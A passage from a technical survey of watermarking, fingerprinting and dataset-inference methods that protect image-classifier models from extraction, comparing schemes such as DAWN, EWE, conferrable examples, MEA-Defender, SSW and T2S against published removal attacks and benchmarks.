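This design only partly follows the rule of leaving the model unchanged. Adding the wave to a finished model's answers could reduce accuracy by an unknown amount, so Charette and colleagues also train the source model with the wave in place. In the comparisons described below, this kept the accuracy loss within 1%.

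Averaging the marked model with N − 1 others divides the height of the wave by N but doesn't change its frequency. To look for the wave, the owner runs the suspect model on images from the attacker's queries, keeps those with a high probability for the target class, and plots that probability against p(x). The owner then measures how much better a wave of frequency f fits the points than a flat line, and compares this with the result for other frequencies. Charette and colleagues needed about 100 points for a copy of one model and 1,000 for a copy of eight.

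For a copy of a single model, a short argument shows why an accurate copy must carry the signal. Let χ₀² be the total squared error of the best flat line through the copy's answers, and χ_f² that of the best wave at frequency f. The power at that frequency is

P(f) = ½(χ₀² − χ_f²)

Suppose the source model's answers on these images follow the wave exactly, and the copy's answers differ from them by a total squared error of L. The source model's wave then fits the copy's answers with error L, so the best-fitting wave has an error of at most L, and P(f) is at least ½(χ₀² − L). This bound is higher when the copy imitates the answers more closely, because L is smaller. Charette and colleagues also state a bound for any number of models, but their proof applies the triangle inequality to squared errors, which do not satisfy it in general.

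A test of the cosine mark on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 ranked 10 copies and 100 unrelated models by signal strength. For copies of one or two models, the cosine mark and DAWN separated the groups about equally well. For copies of four or eight models, the cosine mark was significantly better, though it needed a larger ε. A good ranking does not by itself give the owner a threshold for deciding whether a single suspect model is a copy.

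The watermark depends on both the source model and the attacker's service returning soft labels. If the source model returns only hard labels, the attacker sees the wave only where it changes the top class. The owner also can't plot the probabilities if the attacker's service returns only hard labels.

### Inputs that mislead copies but not independent models

A fingerprint requires no change to the model's answers. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) builds fingerprints from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Many adversarial examples also mislead other models for the same task, which makes them poor evidence of copying. A *conferrable* example misleads the source model and its copies in the same way but does not mislead independent models. Such examples can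 exist because a copy learns from the source model's labels, including the wrong ones, while an independent model learns from correct labels.

For a given wrong label, the conferrability score is

(share of copies misled) × (1 − share of independent models misled)

An input's score is the share of copies it misleads multiplied by the share of independent models it does not mislead. An input that misleads 90% of copies and 20% of independent models scores 0.72, while one that misleads every model scores zero. To measure these shares, the owner leaves the source model unchanged but has to train 18 copies of it and 18 independent models. The owner then uses gradient descent to adjust the pixels of ordinary images and raise their scores, within a limit on the total change, and keeps the images that reach 0.95.

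The examples worked less well on models that had not been used to construct them. On CIFAR-10, with the smallest permitted change, they misled 85% of new copies and 42% of new independent models, for a score of 0.49. With the largest change, the figures were 98% and 75%. An independent model choosing at random among ten classes would match the examples' labels only 10% of the time. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the actual rate is much higher partly because the examples often turn one class into a similar one, such as a cat into a dog, and independent models make the same mistakes.

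The owner therefore can't calculate the decision threshold from the number of classes and must measure it on independent models. The threshold was 75% at one intermediate setting. In a test on ten unseen copies and independent models, every copy scored higher than every independent model. An earlier fingerprint, IPGuard, barely separated the two groups, misleading 17.6% of copies and 16.3% of independent models.

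An attacker can remove this fingerprint without losing accuracy. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered inputs correctly, reduced the match to 15%. The resulting copies were 89.75% accurate, compared with 89.30% for the source model. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet also removed the fingerprint if the attacker had CIFAR-10 images, but not if the attacker had only similar images from another collection.

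### Testing for the owner's training data

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) relies on the fact that every copy learned from the owner's training data, either directly or through the source model. Training pushes examples away from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to another. A model's training examples should therefore have larger margins (distances from the boundary) on average than new examples.

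Maini and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with some informative features and D features of pure noise with variance σ². During training, each example adds its own noise to the weights, with a sign set by its class. When the owner later tests the same example, its noise matches what it added, so its margin is on average Dσ² larger than that of a new example. With a large training set, noise from the other examples hides this difference for any single example, so guessing whether the model trained on it is little better than chance. Averaging over many examples makes the difference visible.

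For deep networks, the owner estimates the margin by a *blind walk*, which starts from an image and takes equal steps in a random direction until the model's label changes. The owner does thirty walks per image and records the distance of each, which requires only hard labels. The owner then trains a small network on the source model's distances to tell training images from other images, and applies it to the suspect model's distances for both groups. A t-test compares the two groups' average scores, and the result is either "stolen" or "inconclusive".

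The table shows p-values from tests with only ten training images. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the suspect model treated both groups alike.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Different architecture, trained from scratch on the owner's data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Extracted with soft labels | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
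| Extracted with hard labels | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Trained on separate data | 0.675 | 1 |

Ten images were too few to identify the CIFAR-100 copies, but in most of the attacks fewer than 50 were enough for a false positive rate of 1%. The walks take just under 30,000 queries for 100 images, whereas Jia and colleagues needed fewer than 100 for EWE.

The model in the second row never used the source model's answers, yet the evidence against it is much stronger than against the extracted copies. Maini and colleagues intend this, because they count unauthorised use of the data as theft. But an honest developer who trained on the same data under a licence, or on the same public collection, would get the same result. The table does not test this case, because its only innocent model was trained on separate data. Dataset inference therefore suits an owner whose training data is private and who can show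 that nobody else had lawful access to it.

The test also needs comparison images that neither model trained on. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) aims to remove that requirement.

### A decoder around an untouched model

*NWaaS* (An, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents ShadowMark, a method for networks that produce images, which lets the owner choose a mark without changing the model. The owner trains two additional networks around the frozen model. A generator turns a secret key into an input for the model, and a decoder turns the model's output into a chosen picture, such as the word "COPYRIGHT". The training loss rewards producing this picture for the correct key and penalises producing it for wrong keys and ordinary inputs.

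To test a suspect model, the owner puts it between the same two networks and measures how closely the picture decoded with the correct key matches the mark. The owner then subtracts the result for a random key and requires a difference above 0.5 to verify the mark. An and colleagues verified the mark in 10 of 12 successful extractions. They left out four other cases because extraction did not produce a good enough copy at a reasonable cost.

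The 12 cases cover only four source models, since six vary the additional networks around one model and four vary the picture for another. Both failures came from the choice of picture. An and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold from experience and report only one independently trained model as a control. They did not test classifiers, whose few output probabilities would give a decoder far less information than an image does.

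### Comparison with an embedded mark

| Method | Cost to honest customers | What a test exposes | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 0.81 points of accuracy on average, compared with an ordinary mark | Inputs with the trigger | Derivation from the marked model |
| DAWN | Up to 0.43% false answers | Images the attacker already has | Training on answers sent to a particular customer |
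| Cosine watermark | Up to 1% of accuracy, and altered probabilities | Ordinary images | Training on the source model's soft labels |
| Conferrable examples | None | Slightly altered images | Mistakes shared with the source model |
| Dataset inference | None | Private training images | Direct or indirect use of the training data |

The cosine watermark stays the most secret during a test, because the owner sends ordinary images and never reveals the direction v. With DAWN, the thief has already seen every trigger-set input but doesn't know which of the original queries belong to the set. The thief could still store all the original queries and give a different answer whenever one of them came back. Szyller and colleagues suggest adding noise to the test images, so that the thief has to search for the nearest stored image instead of an exact match. With 100,000 ImageNet photographs, this search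 took over seven seconds per query, but they compared each query with every stored image, and faster approximate searches exist.

DAWN provides the clearest statistical evidence, because an accurate independent model is unlikely to give the same randomly chosen wrong label. Such a model can still match if the source model's original answer was wrong and the shuffle happened to produce the correct class. A match shows only that the suspect model learned from those answers. Its developer might have bought the labelled images from the customer who made the queries, without knowing where the labels came from.

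An owner can use either conferrable examples or dataset inference on a model that is already deployed. Dataset inference needs no independent models, because it compares the suspect model's margins on two groups of images. For conferrable examples, the decision threshold depends on which independent models the owner measures. Independent models trained on CIFAR-10 matched Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint more often than those trained on a different collection of similar images. An owner who measured only models trained on the different collection could set the threshold too low and accuse an honest competitor who had trained on CIFAR-10.

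## An independent test of eleven watermarks

Most of the evidence so far comes from the designers of each scheme, who also chose which attacks to try. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) checked which of six known kinds of attack had been tried in the original experiments for eleven trigger-set schemes. For ten of the schemes, the designers had tried at most three. Jia and colleagues had tried five, and only they had tested extraction.

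Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarking schemes against the same attacks and presented the results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. No scheme withstood every attack. EWE, which they call "Jia" after its first author, was among the hardest watermarks to remove, but it failed when the attacker started the copy from a network already trained on other images.

### Schemes, attacks and data

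| Where the owner puts the mark | Schemes |
|---|---|
| A trigger set chosen without reference to the model | The abstract images of Adi and colleagues; IBM's content, noise and unrelated variants |
| A trigger set that depends on the trained model | EWE, Frontier Stitching, Blackmarks |
| Parameters or representations | The scheme of Uchida and colleagues, DeepMarks, DeepSigns |
| Answers altered at the query interface | DAWN |

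Frontier Stitching trains the source model to classify adversarial examples correctly, which an ordinary model would often fail to do. Blackmarks divides the classes into two groups and encodes each bit of a message as the group the model assigns to an altered image. DeepMarks writes a message into the weights, much as Uchida and colleagues do, while DeepSigns writes one into the average representations of a class.

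The 29 attacks fall into three categories. In the mildest, the thief blurs, compresses or otherwise alters each image before the stolen model classifies it, to try to spoil the trigger. In the second, the thief alters the model itself, for example by pruning or fine-tuning it. The third is extraction, and nearly all of these attacks need only query access, whereas the other two categories require the model's parameters.

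In the tests where attackers altered the model, they had a third of the training images and the owner had the rest. Extraction takes more data, so in the extraction tests the attacker had every training image, but not the correct labels. The source models were a wide residual network with 94.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 with 75.48% on ImageNet. They are a harder test for EWE than the 2021 networks, because both are large residual networks and the CIFAR-10 model is about nine percentage points more accurate than the one Jia and colleagues watermarked.

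### Both sides choose their settings

A watermark or an attack can fail because of poor settings. Lukas and colleagues therefore tried several settings for most schemes and attacks and treated the choice as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An attack succeeds if it brings the watermark success rate below the decision threshold and lowers the model's accuracy by at most five percentage points. The attacker's payoff is the resulting model's accuracy if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails.

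Suppose the owner can choose between two settings and the attacker between two attacks:

| Owner's setting | Payoff of attack A | Payoff of attack B | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mark | 93 | 92 | 93 |
| Strong mark | 0 | 91 | 91 |

The owner chooses the strong mark because it limits the attacker's score to 91, and the attacker responds with attack B. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. The strong mark still counts as broken. A scheme is robust only if it has at least one setting for which every attack scores zero.

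The table shows a worst case for the owner, because filling it in requires the secret trigger set, which a real thief would not have. A thief might run the right attack with the wrong settings and never find out that the watermark was still there.

### Thresholds from unmarked models

Deciding whether a watermark has been removed requires a threshold, and Lukas and colleagues found that many of the original papers gave no method for setting one. Unless the watermark's labels are random, the owner has to test many unmarked models to measure how often they match the labels by accident. This rate varies with the models' architecture and training. With Frontier Stitching, an innocent developer can raise it unknowingly by using adversarial training, because the scheme treats correct answers to adversarial examples as evidence of copying.

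For each scheme, Lukas and colleagues generated 100 random keys of 100 items or bits each and tested them on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They fitted a normal distribution to the results and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it 5% of the time.

| Scheme | Threshold on CIFAR-10 (%) | Threshold on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images with random labels | 15.04 | 0.66 |
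| IBM, content | 7.17 | 0.18 |
| IBM, noise | 48.67 | 2.29 |
| EWE | 5.18 | 16.38 |
| Frontier Stitching | 53.30 | 71.64 |
| Blackmarks | 62.25 | 80.73 |
| DAWN | 16.41 | 0.61 |

The first row agrees with theory, since random guessing among ten classes gives more than 15 matches in 100 about 4% of the time.

Unusually, EWE's threshold is higher on ImageNet, even though a random guess among 1,000 classes would be right only 0.1% of the time. The choice of classes probably explains this. EWE was set up to use the two most similar classes, which on ImageNet were the tiger shark (source) and the hammerhead shark (target). An unmarked model may well classify some images of tiger sharks with a small square on them as hammerheads. IBM's content mark also used tiger sharks as the source, but its target was the stingray, and its threshold was only 0.18%.

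On CIFAR-10, by contrast, where the classes were deer and frog, unmarked models gave the target label so rarely that the threshold was only about six matches in 100. It would have been 16 if they had guessed at random among ten classes. The average rate of 18.74% that Jia and colleagues found in their own CIFAR-10 copies would easily pass the lower threshold.

These thresholds are lenient. Adi and colleagues require nearly every label to match, and DAWN used 50%. The weakened marks therefore didn't fail the test because the thresholds were too strict. But a mark that only just passes would be weak evidence in a dispute.

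### Which marks survived

Altering the images rarely removed a mark, although it often weakened one. Altering the model was more effective. Every mark on CIFAR-10, and every mark except EWE on ImageNet, was removed by at least one such attack. Extraction removed the most marks overall. When the extracted model had the same architecture as the original and the queries were task images, extraction removed all four marks whose trigger sets were chosen without reference to the model, on both datasets.

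Lukas and colleagues removed some watermarks mainly with attacks they designed for those schemes. DeepSigns depends on the order of the neurons in a layer, which a thief can change without affecting the model's answers. On CIFAR-10, the only attack that removed DAWN averaged the model's answers over several altered versions of each image.

No single attack removed every mark on both datasets. Transfer learning came closest. In this attack, the attacker takes a network already trained for another task and continues training it on the source model's answers. On ImageNet, IBM's noise mark and Blackmarks survived it. Lukas and colleagues say transfer learning removed every mark on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results list DAWN as surviving it there. Combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less confident, removed all eleven marks on both datasets. An attacker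 who used this combination would not need to know which scheme the owner had chosen.

### How EWE fared

Lukas and colleagues tested a version of EWE that differed from the original. They added the mark to a network they had already trained, and they entangled only one layer because computing the loss on all of them took too much GPU memory. They also drew the trigger set from the task's own classes, whereas Jia and colleagues recommended outside images for residual networks. They tried three strengths for the entanglement term on CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet.

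Marking in this form took a little over 1.6% of the original training time on ImageNet and, like most of the schemes, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But Lukas and colleagues noticed that EWE and IBM's content mark sometimes left the source model unable to recognize one class at all. With 1,000 classes, that lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points, but it makes the model useless to a customer who needs to identify that class, such as tiger sharks.

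The table gives the outcome of selected attacks on EWE. "No" can mean either that the mark survived or that the attacker lost too much accuracy.

| Attack | Succeeded on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the inputs | No | No |
| Strong regularisation, then fine-tuning | Yes | No |
| Reconstructing the trigger and training it away | No | No |
| Extraction, same architecture | No | No |
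| Extraction, different architecture | Yes | No |
| Extraction with images from another collection | No | No |
| Transfer learning | Yes | Yes |

EWE was the only scheme to survive extraction with the same architecture on both datasets. It was designed for this attack, and the result supports Jia and colleagues' central claim on much larger networks than they had tried.

EWE relies on the copy developing features like the source model's, which is consistent with its failure under transfer learning. A network that already has good features for photographs can use them to reach the same answers. Lukas and colleagues suggest that EWE's mark lies in low-level features, such as edges and textures, which transfer learning does not relearn, but they did not test this directly. The pretrained network also had a different architecture from the source model. On ImageNet, however, changing the architecture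 alone did not remove the mark, so the pretraining was probably responsible for its removal there.

### What removal cost the attacker

Jia and colleagues had argued that an attacker could remove their mark only by giving up accuracy or doing more computation. Lukas and colleagues found that transfer learning removed the mark with less computation than training from scratch. On one graphics processor, training the ImageNet model from scratch took about 100 hours, or $43 at the cloud prices of the time, while transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. On CIFAR-10, training from scratch took an hour, and transfer learning needed about 40% of that.

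The loss of accuracy was more substantial, at least on ImageNet, the harder task. Removing EWE lowered the ImageNet model's accuracy by three percentage points, the most for any scheme, while removing any of the others lowered it by at most two. On CIFAR-10, removing any of the marks lowered accuracy by less than one point. A three-point loss could matter to a thief who wants to compete on quality, but one who mainly wants a cheap, working classifier would probably accept it.

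The main remaining obstacle for an attacker was data. On CIFAR-10, making a copy accurate enough to count as a success took about 5,000 unlabelled task images with transfer learning and about 20,000 with extraction from scratch. On ImageNet, both methods needed at least 500,000, or 39% of the training set. Images from another collection were a poor substitute, because the resulting copies kept almost all the watermarks on CIFAR-10 and were too inaccurate to be useful on ImageNet. A watermark is therefore a better deterrent when outsiders have few suitable images than when the task uses everyday photographs.

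In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that anyone with enough data and computing power for extraction would probably train their own model instead. The dollar figures are evidence against this, and so is the cost of labels, which extraction avoids. Their argument is stronger for the case they study, in which the owner publishes the parameters under a licence, because a thief can then alter the model with far less data than extraction needs and has little reason to extract it.

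### Two tests from the same period

The 2022 results broadly agree with those of Shafieinejad and colleagues, whose extraction attack removed three ordinary kinds of mark in 2019. They also tested a faster attack for thieves who have the model's parameters, which regularises the network strongly and then fine-tunes it. On CIFAR-10, this attack reached the same accuracy as extraction in 20 to 33 minutes, compared with 158 to 244. It left all three marks within 13 percentage points of chance. In the 2022 test, the same kind of attack failed against IBM's noise mark on both datasets, possibly because the owner could now choose settings that resisted it.

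Shafieinejad and colleagues also found that extraction removed watermarks more completely when the source model was more accurate. An inaccurate source model tends to favour the owner's chosen class on ordinary images too, and the copy learns this bias. Tests on inaccurate source models may therefore make a watermark look more durable than it is.

For their other attack, they trained a small network to tell marked models from unmarked ones by their first-layer weights and typical activations. After training on 294 MNIST models, it classified all 33 test models correctly. This detector would weaken the deterrent, since a thief would no longer have to guess whether the mark was gone. But the thief must know the type of mark and train many accurate models to build the detector. For networks the size of the ImageNet model, that would cost thousands of dollars at the prices above. Shafieinejad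 and colleagues did not test the detector on entangled marks.

Lee and colleagues tested eleven schemes on five datasets, including seven schemes that Lukas and colleagues had tested. Their attacker has the source model and half of the test images, and can add images from other collections. They also considered an attacker who knows which scheme the owner used and generates imitation trigger inputs to train the new model to answer them differently. The table shows EWE's watermark success rates in percent.

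| Dataset | Source model | After fine-tuning | In a copy | In a copy by an attacker who knows the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 99.81 | 99.93 | 96.20 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 81.25 | 27.34 | 75.78 | 25.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.54 | 4.57 | 52.02 | 37.62 |
| TinyImageNet | 60.94 | 2.68 | 8.04 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.76 | 40.89 | 35.68 | 21.35 |

On MNIST, only a filter that recognised the owner's test queries defeated the mark. On CIFAR-10, oddly, the copy gave the target label 52% of the time, far more often than the source model did. Some of this probably reflects a general bias in the copy, so without a comparison with unmarked models it would be poor evidence that the copy inherited the mark. Copies of the TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 models lost too much accuracy for the attack to count as a success.

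Lee and colleagues conclude that attackers can break all eleven schemes, but their summary counts a mark as lost when its rate falls below 80%. By that rule, a traffic-sign copy at 75.78% has lost its mark, although a model that wasn't copied would almost never match so many labels by chance. They acknowledge that the right threshold is hard to choose and also give results for lower ones. After fine-tuning without knowledge of the scheme, 36 of their 55 marked models counted as having lost the mark at a threshold of 80%, and 19 at 10%.

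The two studies disagree most clearly about IBM's unrelated images. Lee and colleagues rated this the most robust of their schemes, and its success rate was still 95.26% in a CIFAR-10 copy. Lukas and colleagues found that extraction removed it on both datasets. The queries probably explain much of the difference. Lukas and colleagues used images from the task, while Lee and colleagues relied heavily on images from other collections. Those images are more likely to resemble an out-of-distribution trigger set and so to carry the mark into the copy. When Lukas and colleagues used images from another collection, their CIFAR-10 copies also kept nearly all their marks.

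### Benchmarks since 2022

Later tests also found that a mark can be strong in the source model and weak in a copy. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, ran twelve extraction attacks against twelve defences for graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. Most marks based on parameters or triggers were nearly perfect in the protected model but lost much of their signal in the copies. Defences that act when the model answers a query survived in part. In October 2026, Poursiami and colleagues found the same loss for out-of-distribution triggers. *ComMark* (2025) reports that most methods resist extraction only in particular settings, with two exceptions, including its own design.

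Later work weakens the finding that no single attack removes every mark. *Neural Dehydration* (2023) describes an attack that removed all ten black-box marks it was tried on, with little or no data, while preserving at least 90% of the model's usefulness. This standard is looser than the five-point limit, since a model with 94% accuracy could lose about nine points and still meet it. The attack also needs the model's parameters, so it applies to stolen models and finished copies.

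Attacks of this kind reconstruct something close to the owner's trigger and train the model to ignore it. Qiu and colleagues point out that a network usually responds to many patterns that resemble the trigger, so an attacker has many possible substitutes. They therefore train the source model to give inputs with these similar patterns their correct labels, and report that the watermark then survives six recent removal attacks. This approach is in some tension with that of Lee and colleagues, who recommend giving every trigger input the same label because the network then learns a general rule that is harder to erase.

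*DeepTracer* (2025) reports worse results for EWE's source models than the 2022 test did. EWE lowered accuracy by 5.17 and 4.14 percentage points on two datasets and raised it by 7.42 on a third. The watermark's success rates in the three marked models were 100%, 19.44% and 64.51%. *DeepTracer* uses a decision threshold of 20%, so the second model would fail verification even before an attack, although an unmarked model gave the target label only 0.91% of the time.

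## Later designs meant to survive extraction

EWE mixes trigger-set inputs with ordinary ones inside the source model, but the owner finds out only afterwards whether a copy inherits the watermark. Researchers have since tried to make copies inherit it more reliably. Some change the trigger inputs, or how the source model separates them from other inputs, so that its answers to ordinary queries contain more of the watermark. Others train a stand-in copy during watermarking and adjust the watermark until the stand-in inherits it.

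### Trigger inputs made from two classes

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds each trigger input from two ordinary images of different classes. For CIFAR-10, it pastes a cropped photograph of a car over the right half of a photograph of an aeroplane and labels the result "bird". An attacker's queries include many cars and aeroplanes, so a copy has to learn the features in both halves. An independent model learns them too, but it should label the combined image "car" or "aeroplane". *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) fused training images in a similar way to protect a watermark against fine-tuning and pruning.

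Familiar features in the trigger inputs aren't enough to transfer the watermark to a copy, so Lv and colleagues add two terms to the training loss for those inputs. The first trains the source model to label them "bird". The second keeps the model's output for a trigger input close to its outputs for plain cars and plain aeroplanes, so that the trigger inputs stay within the range of outputs that ordinary queries return. A copy gave the owner's label to 26.95% of the trigger inputs when the source model was trained with only the first term, and to 76.20% when it was trained with both. The two terms conflict, so an algorithm rebalances their weights during training.

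A further term trains the source model to answer "car" or "aeroplane" for images that combine cars and aeroplanes in other ways, such as blending their pixels. Without it, the model also called 51.68% of these images "bird", which could help a thief who experiments with mixtures to find the two classes. The term reduced this share to 5.32%.

Lv and colleagues set the decision threshold at 30% after testing 200 unmarked and 200 marked models. The watermark success rate in the copies ranged from 84.40% to 97.93% under three kinds of extraction on CIFAR-10. It ranged from 59.20% to 96.40% on a face-recognition task with 1,283 people, which is many more classes than EWE's designers had tried.

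They also compared their mark with EWE on CIFAR-10. When the source model and the copy were both ResNet-18, the rates were 71.05% for their mark and 18.74% for EWE, the latter taken from Jia and colleagues' published results. When the copy was a GoogLeNet instead, the rates were 83.54% for their mark and 3.37% for EWE. EWE's poor result fits Lukas and colleagues' finding that changing the architecture was enough to remove it on CIFAR-10.

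*DeepTracer* extends the idea to four classes. The owner groups the classes by their features, takes one from each of four groups, and combines a quarter-size image of each into one picture. The target label is the class to which an unmarked model gives the lowest probability for such pictures. An extra loss term draws the outputs for each class together, including those for the trigger inputs that share its label. Finally, the owner extracts a trial copy and keeps only the trigger inputs that work on both the source model and the copy but not on an unmarked model. In one test, this selection raised the trigger inputs' success rate on a copy from 94.61% to 98.75%.

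### A margin around each trigger input

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, use 100 ordinary photographs as trigger inputs. They give each a random wrong label and do not otherwise train the source model on them. During verification, a filter for out-of-distribution inputs would detect few of them, and, as with the random labels of Adi and colleagues, recording one trigger input does not reveal the others. An independent model should classify the photographs correctly, and the unmarked model that Kim and colleagues tested matched none of the 100 labels.

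With ordinary training, a mark like this disappears completely in extraction. Kim and colleagues trained a source model that matched all 100 trigger labels, but its copy matched none. The source model had learned each trigger image as an isolated exception close to the decision boundary, so a copy with nearly the same boundary can easily leave such an image on the other side.

Their remedy is to make the exception larger. If the owner labels a photograph of a dog "ship", the source model has to answer "ship" for every slightly altered version of the photograph as well. In symbols, the training loss is

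L = (loss on ordinary images) + λ × (average over trigger images of max ℓ(x + δ, y′))

where y′ is the owner's label, ℓ is the cross-entropy, and the maximum is over all changes δ of at most 5/255 of the full brightness range in any pixel. Finding the exact maximum is impractical. The owner approximates it by taking five small steps, each of which changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and then trains the network on the result. EWE's optional adjustment of its trigger inputs uses a single step of the same kind.

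The larger margin has an effect similar to entanglement. In a small synthetic example, Kim and colleagues found that it moved the trigger image's representation into the region occupied by the class it was labelled as, so a copy that learned to recognise that class gave the trigger image the same label. On CIFAR-10, an attack had to alter a typical trigger image's pixels by about 2.3% of the brightness range to change the source model's answer, but by only 0.9% to change the answer of a copy trained on soft labels. The copy had therefore kept part of the margin, but a trigger image that started with a small margin could still lose its label.

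The main test used ResNet-34 for both source and copy, and gave the attacker the owner's ordinary training images. Copies trained on soft labels matched 82.00% of the owner's labels on CIFAR-10 and 70.67% on CIFAR-100. When the attacker used VGG11, an older type of convolutional network, the match rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 32.00%. That is still strong evidence of copying, since an independent model should match almost none of the labels.

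Marking a model this way lowers its accuracy considerably. The marked CIFAR-10 model reached 87.81%, compared with 93.10% for one trained on the same kind of trigger set without the margin. The copies avoided much of this loss. Those trained on soft labels reached 91.17%, so a thief would have had a better classifier than the owner. On CIFAR-100, the marked model reached 62.13%, about nine points below the unmarked network. A wrong label that holds across a neighbourhood probably affects similar photographs too. Kim and colleagues found that a larger margin, or more than 100 trigger images, lowered accuracy further.

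### Training against a simulated theft

None of these losses directly measures how a copy will behave. *Deep Neural Network Watermarking against Model Extraction Attack* (Tan, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) presents SSW, a scheme that trains two extra networks, called shadow models, as part of the marking process. The positive shadow model learns from the source model's answers, as a thief's copy would, and the negative one learns from the correct labels, as an independent model would.

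The owner then alters the trigger images until the source model and the positive shadow model give them the chosen label and the negative shadow model does not. Without the negative shadow model, the easiest way to get a copy to output "bird" would be to make the trigger image look like a bird, which any competent classifier would also label "bird". The owner repeatedly trains the source model on the current trigger set, updates the positive shadow model using the source model's outputs, and adjusts the images again. Finally, the owner keeps the images most suitable for verification.

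In SSW, the stand-in copy influences the source model only through the changing trigger images. In T2S ("tuning to survive"), Mei and colleagues keep the trigger images fixed and send the copy's error on those images directly back to the source model. Because the images never change, T2S does not need a negative shadow model to stop them drifting towards the target class.

Write t for the source model's parameters and s for those of the stand-in copy. Let D be the distance between the two models' soft labels on a batch of ordinary images. The copy takes one training step to imitate the source model:

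new s = s − λ ∂D/∂s

where λ is the size of the step. D depends on the source model's answers, so the new value of s depends on t. Now let W be the new copy's cross-entropy on the trigger set, which is high when the copy lacks the mark. The chain rule gives the effect on W of a small change in the source model:

∂W/∂t = ∂W/∂s × ∂s/∂t

The first factor describes how the copy's parameters would have to change to improve the mark, and the second how they respond to a change in the source model.

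For example, suppose each model has a single parameter, D = ½(s − t)², and λ = 0.1. If s is 1 and t is 2, the copy moves a tenth of the way towards the source model and reaches 1.1. Raising t slightly would raise the new s by a tenth as much, so the second factor is 0.1. Suppose also that the copy would carry the mark perfectly at s = 3 and that W = ½(s − 3)². At s = 1.1 the first factor is −1.9, and the product is −0.19. The negative sign means raising t would improve the mark in the copy.

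The second factor also prevents the owner from placing the mark where extraction would not copy it, because T2S can strengthen the mark only through parameters that affect ordinary answers. In the two-input network of Jia and colleagues, the mark depended on a weight that had no effect on the answers to task queries. Changing that weight would not change a copy trained on those answers, so the second factor would be zero and T2S would not adjust the weight.

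The owner starts with an ordinary marked model as the source and an unmarked model as the stand-in copy, and then repeats the following steps:

1. The source model labels a batch of ordinary training images, and the stand-in copy takes a training step towards those soft labels.
2. The owner measures the copy's error on a batch of trigger inputs and works out ∂W/∂t.
3. The owner updates the source model to lower W and its own error on the ordinary images. A weight α determines how much the second aim counts.

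Step 3 does not include the source model's own outputs on the trigger inputs, yet after training the model still gave the owner's label to all of them. When both models started from random parameters, accuracy was only 36.47% after 30 passes through CIFAR-10.

T2S needs a lot of memory because ∂s/∂t contains second derivatives of D. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 425 seconds and 4.9 gigabytes with batches of 100, or 137 seconds and 17.6 gigabytes with batches of 1,000. One or two passes are usually enough, so the extra time is modest for a network of this size. For much larger networks, memory is likely to be a bigger constraint than time.

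### The comparison with EWE and SSW

Mei and colleagues tested T2S on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On the two CIFAR tasks, the default trigger set was 500 images with an added pattern that a network had learned to associate with one class, such as "truck". They labeled all 500 as another class, such as "frog". The table gives watermark success rates in the copies, in percent, with the spread across five runs.

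| Dataset | Labels | EWE | SSW, added after training | SSW, from scratch | T2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Soft | 15.00 ± 9.12 | 65.25 ± 16.19 | 89.60 ± 6.91 | 99.87 ± 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard | 0.60 ± 0.80 | 21.60 ± 11.61 | 72.40 ± 6.35 | 97.56 ± 2.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft | 50.76 ± 16.91 | 91.24 ± 3.71 | 92.73 ± 3.15 | 95.42 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard | 3.62 ± 2.01 | 15.41 ± 6.96 | 34.75 ± 10.43 | 68.68 ± 3.61 |
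| Tiny-ImageNet | Soft | 43.76 ± 20.55 | 84.83 ± 7.82 | 89.28 ± 10.11 | 93.93 ± 1.42 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Hard | 10.37 ± 13.82 | 86.71 ± 8.24 | 88.02 ± 8.97 | 90.40 ± 4.11 |

T2S had the highest average in every row, but its lead over the better version of SSW was small except on CIFAR-10 and with hard labels on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet the two were too close to rank. The gap between EWE and the schemes that simulate a theft was larger.

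In 2021, Jia and colleagues embedded only about a quarter of EWE's mark in their CIFAR-10 source model, so a better-embedded mark might have survived extraction better. Mei and colleagues later tested EWE on CIFAR-10 using the code from Lukas and colleagues' survey. Their source model gave the target label to the whole trigger set, but the copies gave it to only 15% of the set on average. That average would pass the threshold of about 5% that Lukas and colleagues measured on unmarked models, but the copies vary enough that some could fall close to it.

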